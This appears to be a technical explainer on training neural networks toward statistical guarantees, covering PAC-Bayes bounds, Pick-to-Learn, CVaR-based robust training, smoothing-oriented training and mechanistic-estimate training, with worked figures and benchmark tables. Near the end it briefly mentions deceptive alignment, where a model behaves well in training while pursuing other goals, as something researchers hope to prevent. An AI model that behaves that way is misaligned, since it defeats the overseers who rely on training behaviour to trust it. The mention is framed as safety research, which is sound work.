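Some methods certify a network using its own training data. Their guarantees include a penalty that grows with how far training moved the network from a starting point fixed in advance, instead of being the same for every network that training might have chosen.

PAC-Bayes bounds, named after "probably approximately correct" learning and Bayesian statistics, apply to a randomised network whose weights are drawn afresh from a probability distribution. The developer chooses a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the certifying data. Training may then use the data to choose another distribution, Q. If networks drawn from Q make no errors on n training examples, then with confidence 1 − δ their average failure probability is at most

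(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. Suppose P adds normal noise with standard deviation s to each initial weight, and Q adds the same noise to each trained weight. The divergence is then the sum of the squared weight changes divided by 2s².

For a network with 13,000 parameters and 10,000 examples, the limit on the failure probability depends heavily on how far the parameters move. If each moves by a tenth of s, the divergence is 65 and the failure probability is at most 0.75% at 99% confidence. If each moves by s, the divergence is 6,500 and the limit rises to 65%. A larger s reduces the divergence but makes the weights noisier, which may cause errors on the training examples. Developers can include this trade-off in the loss, so that training minimises the certified limit.

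In practice the bounds tend to be loose. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) notes that even the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary train/test split. Developers can tighten the bounds by using some of the data to choose the prior, but then only the remaining examples count towards n, so this also holds data back.

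Researchers have begun to apply these bounds to language models. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several bounds on models that judge the safety of other models' outputs, and finds that the choice of formula alone measurably changes the guarantee. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives non-trivial error bounds for any network by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. When the network is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree, so the network's error rate is at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring the disagreement requires inputs that were not used in training, but they do not need labels.

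### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, introduced, can be wrapped around any learning algorithm. It tries to find a small part of the data that is enough to train the network. The version for classifiers in *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) works like this:

1. Start with an initial network and an empty list of picked examples.
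2. Find the example outside the list on which the network has the highest loss.
3. If that loss is below ln 2, stop. The network then gives the correct class a probability above one half on every example it hasn't picked.
4. Otherwise add the example to the list, train the network on the whole list, and go back to step 2.

The examples left over at the end act much like test data, since the network was never trained on them. The algorithm did check them when deciding what to pick, but leaving any of them out would not have changed its choices (the preference property). Adding a new example that the final network gets wrong would have changed the list of picked examples, so an upper bound on the probability of such a change also bounds the failure probability.

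The limit depends on the number of examples N, the number picked k, and δ. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, give it as the value of ε that solves

C(N, k)·(1 − ε)^(N−k) = (δ/N)·Σ (from m = k to N − 1) C(m, k)·(1 − ε)^(m−k).

Solving this for 10,000 examples and 99% confidence gives the following limits:

| Examples picked | Limit on the failure probability |
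|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 11.2% |

A developer who held back 5,000 examples and found 50 errors would also get a limit of about 1.4%. Pick-to-Learn can therefore match a held-out test if 100 examples are enough to learn the task, but if the task takes 1,000, the held-out test will probably give a much lower limit.

Paccagnan and Tirlea proved that no better general formula follows from the preference property alone. They constructed an algorithm that sorts random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the smallest ones that fall below a series of thresholds. The limits for this algorithm are wrong with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to δ. However, the limit for a particular network may still be far above its true failure probability.

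Marks and Paccagnan, in *Pick-to-Learn and Self-Certified Gaussian Process Approximations*, call the train-test split the "gold standard" and say that many bounds that don't use held-out data fail to improve on it. They consider Pick-to-Learn promising but list drawbacks, including extra computation and the need for data the model can fit without contradictions. A single mislabelled example can keep the loop running for a long time. The method is most attractive when data are scarce and training takes little computation, as in some control problems. Garatti (2025), in *Pick-To-Learn for Systems and Control*, reports better designs and certificates than the previous best on benchmarks for predicting which states a system can reach.

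### Training for robustness to most changes

Other training methods try to make failures rarer without establishing how rare they are. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed training networks to withstand most small changes instead of all of them. For each training example, they aim to lower a quantile of the loss under random changes, the value that the loss exceeds with probability ρ. Setting ρ to 0 amounts to worst-case training, and a larger ρ ignores more of the worst changes.

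Suppose the output y of the two-input network is a loss and the inputs are random points in the square. The average loss is 0.67 and the maximum is 2. With ρ = 10%, the quantile is 1.63. Quantiles are hard to minimise directly, so the method minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead. CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of losses, which is 1.81 here. It is never below the quantile, so lowering CVaR enough also lowers the quantile.

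Zhang and colleagues compared such methods with adversarial training on 229 networks. The table shows results for one architecture on CIFAR-10. The two columns for random changes count only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered.

| Training method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under strong attacks | Still correct, random changes up to 0.03 | Still correct, random changes up to 0.1 | Seconds per pass through the data |
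|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 78.6% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 97.0% | 160 |

AT-PR is a hybrid that attacks each image from several starting points and trains on the failure with the largest region of other failures around it. Adversarial training beat both noise training and CVaR on random changes, although it targets worst-case ones. CVaR was also slower than adversarial training, although Robey and colleagues had reported that it needed considerably less computation. The benchmark paper cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods that target random changes.

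That conclusion depends partly on leaving out the images a network gets wrong from the start. If those count as failures too, multiplying the columns gives a rough overall success rate. For changes up to 0.03, it is about 93% with noise training and 84% with adversarial training. For changes up to 0.1, it is about 78% with noise training and 81% with adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice when the changes are large or an attacker chooses them, but its advantage under mild random noise comes mostly from leaving out the images the network already gets wrong.

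A newer method has raised robustness to large random changes a little further. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) trains on randomly sampled attacks and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, one network trained this way withstood 67% of random changes at scale 0.2, compared with 59% for ordinary adversarial training. But accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 24% to 17%.

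The theory behind the method does not fully explain this gain. The main theorem's lower bound on robustness to random changes amounts to Markov's inequality. The failure probability is at most the average loss under these changes divided by the smallest loss that a failure can have. Minimising that average means training on random noise, and the paper's convergence theorem shows that the exactly weighted method approaches the same gradient. The weights in the practical version vary much less. With the suggested setting of 0.001, an example with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% of the weight of an example with no loss, so the method is close to adversarial training with equal weights.

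### Preparing a network for smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius grows with the share of noisy copies of an input that the base network assigns to the top class. If this share rises from 70% to 92% for an image, the certified radius grows from about 0.5σ to 1.4σ. Training should therefore make the base network's answers under Gaussian noise as consistent as possible.

The basic approach is to train on noisy images. In Zhang and colleagues' results, an ordinary network withstood 31% of the largest Gaussian changes on average, while a network trained with Gaussian noise withstood 70%.

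Salman and colleagues (2019) combined noise with adversarial training. At each step, they looked for a small change to an image that raised the average loss over several noisy copies of it, then trained on noisy copies of the changed image. This search attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base network. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy was 56% at radius 0.5 and 20% at radius 3.0, compared with 49% and 12% for Cohen and colleagues.

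The certificate still comes from sampling noisy copies of the input after training. Bad training therefore makes the certified radii small or causes abstentions, but it does not make the certificates false.

### Training on mechanistic estimates

All the methods so far learn from samples, so they get little information about a failure that never appears in one. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million and a loss of one million. It adds 1 to the average loss, which may be more than everything else combined. Yet a training run that draws 100,000 samples has about a 90% chance of never drawing the event, in which case training doesn't adjust the weights to avoid it.

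Training on a mechanistic estimate of the average loss, calculated from the weights, could make a rare event less likely without a single sample of it. Suppose the event occurs when some value inside the network exceeds a limit, and that this value is estimated to be roughly normal with a mean 4.75 standard deviations below the limit. The event then has an estimated probability of about one in a million. If its loss is one million, it contributes about 1.0 to the average loss, and lowering the mean by another tenth of a standard deviation cuts that contribution to about 0.6. Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can reduce it.

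The same calculation is exact for the adjustable version of the two-input network, in which the weight on x2 is a. If both inputs are standard normal variables, the average of y is √(2(1 + a²)/π). Its slope at a = 1 is 0.56, so a developer can tell without running the network that reducing a would lower the average.

Wu and colleagues tested this kind of training in a small distillation experiment, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher had random weights and 16 units per layer, the student had 8 units per layer, and both had four hidden layers. They trained one student with the gradient of a mechanistic estimate of its difference from the teacher, and another with ordinary gradients from samples, using about the same computation per step. Mechanistic training worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

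The researchers suggest that the estimates became less reliable as training moved the student away from random weights. The networks were also very narrow, and the method's accuracy depends on width. The experiment shows that training on such estimates is possible, but it used an ordinary imitation loss, so it did not test whether the method avoids rare disasters better than sampling does. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the method eventually will, and that it could prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well on every training input while pursuing other goals.

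An earlier experiment, in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), had a more favourable result. It trained a small recurrent network on a toy task to maximise accuracy. Accuracy on a finite sample gives no gradient, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes an answer. But accuracy over the whole input distribution changes smoothly, and a deductive estimate can track those changes. Training on such estimates often led to higher accuracy than training on the usual cross-entropy loss.

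Training on an estimate can also make it less accurate, because gradient descent can lower the estimate by moving to weights for which it is too low. A developer would need independent evidence that the estimate had stayed accurate, and sampling cannot easily provide that evidence for very rare failures.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Seldonian algorithms, PAC-Bayes training and Pick-to-Learn produce a certificate along with the network. Their guarantees are still statistical and hold only for inputs from the same distribution as the data. The other methods return only a network, which needs a separate certificate regardless of the training objective.

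For most developers, the held-out test is the best default. It works with any training method and usually gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. If the test data are fresh, the developer can use CVaR, adversarial training or a mechanistic estimate to find the candidate network without having to trust the theory behind any of them.
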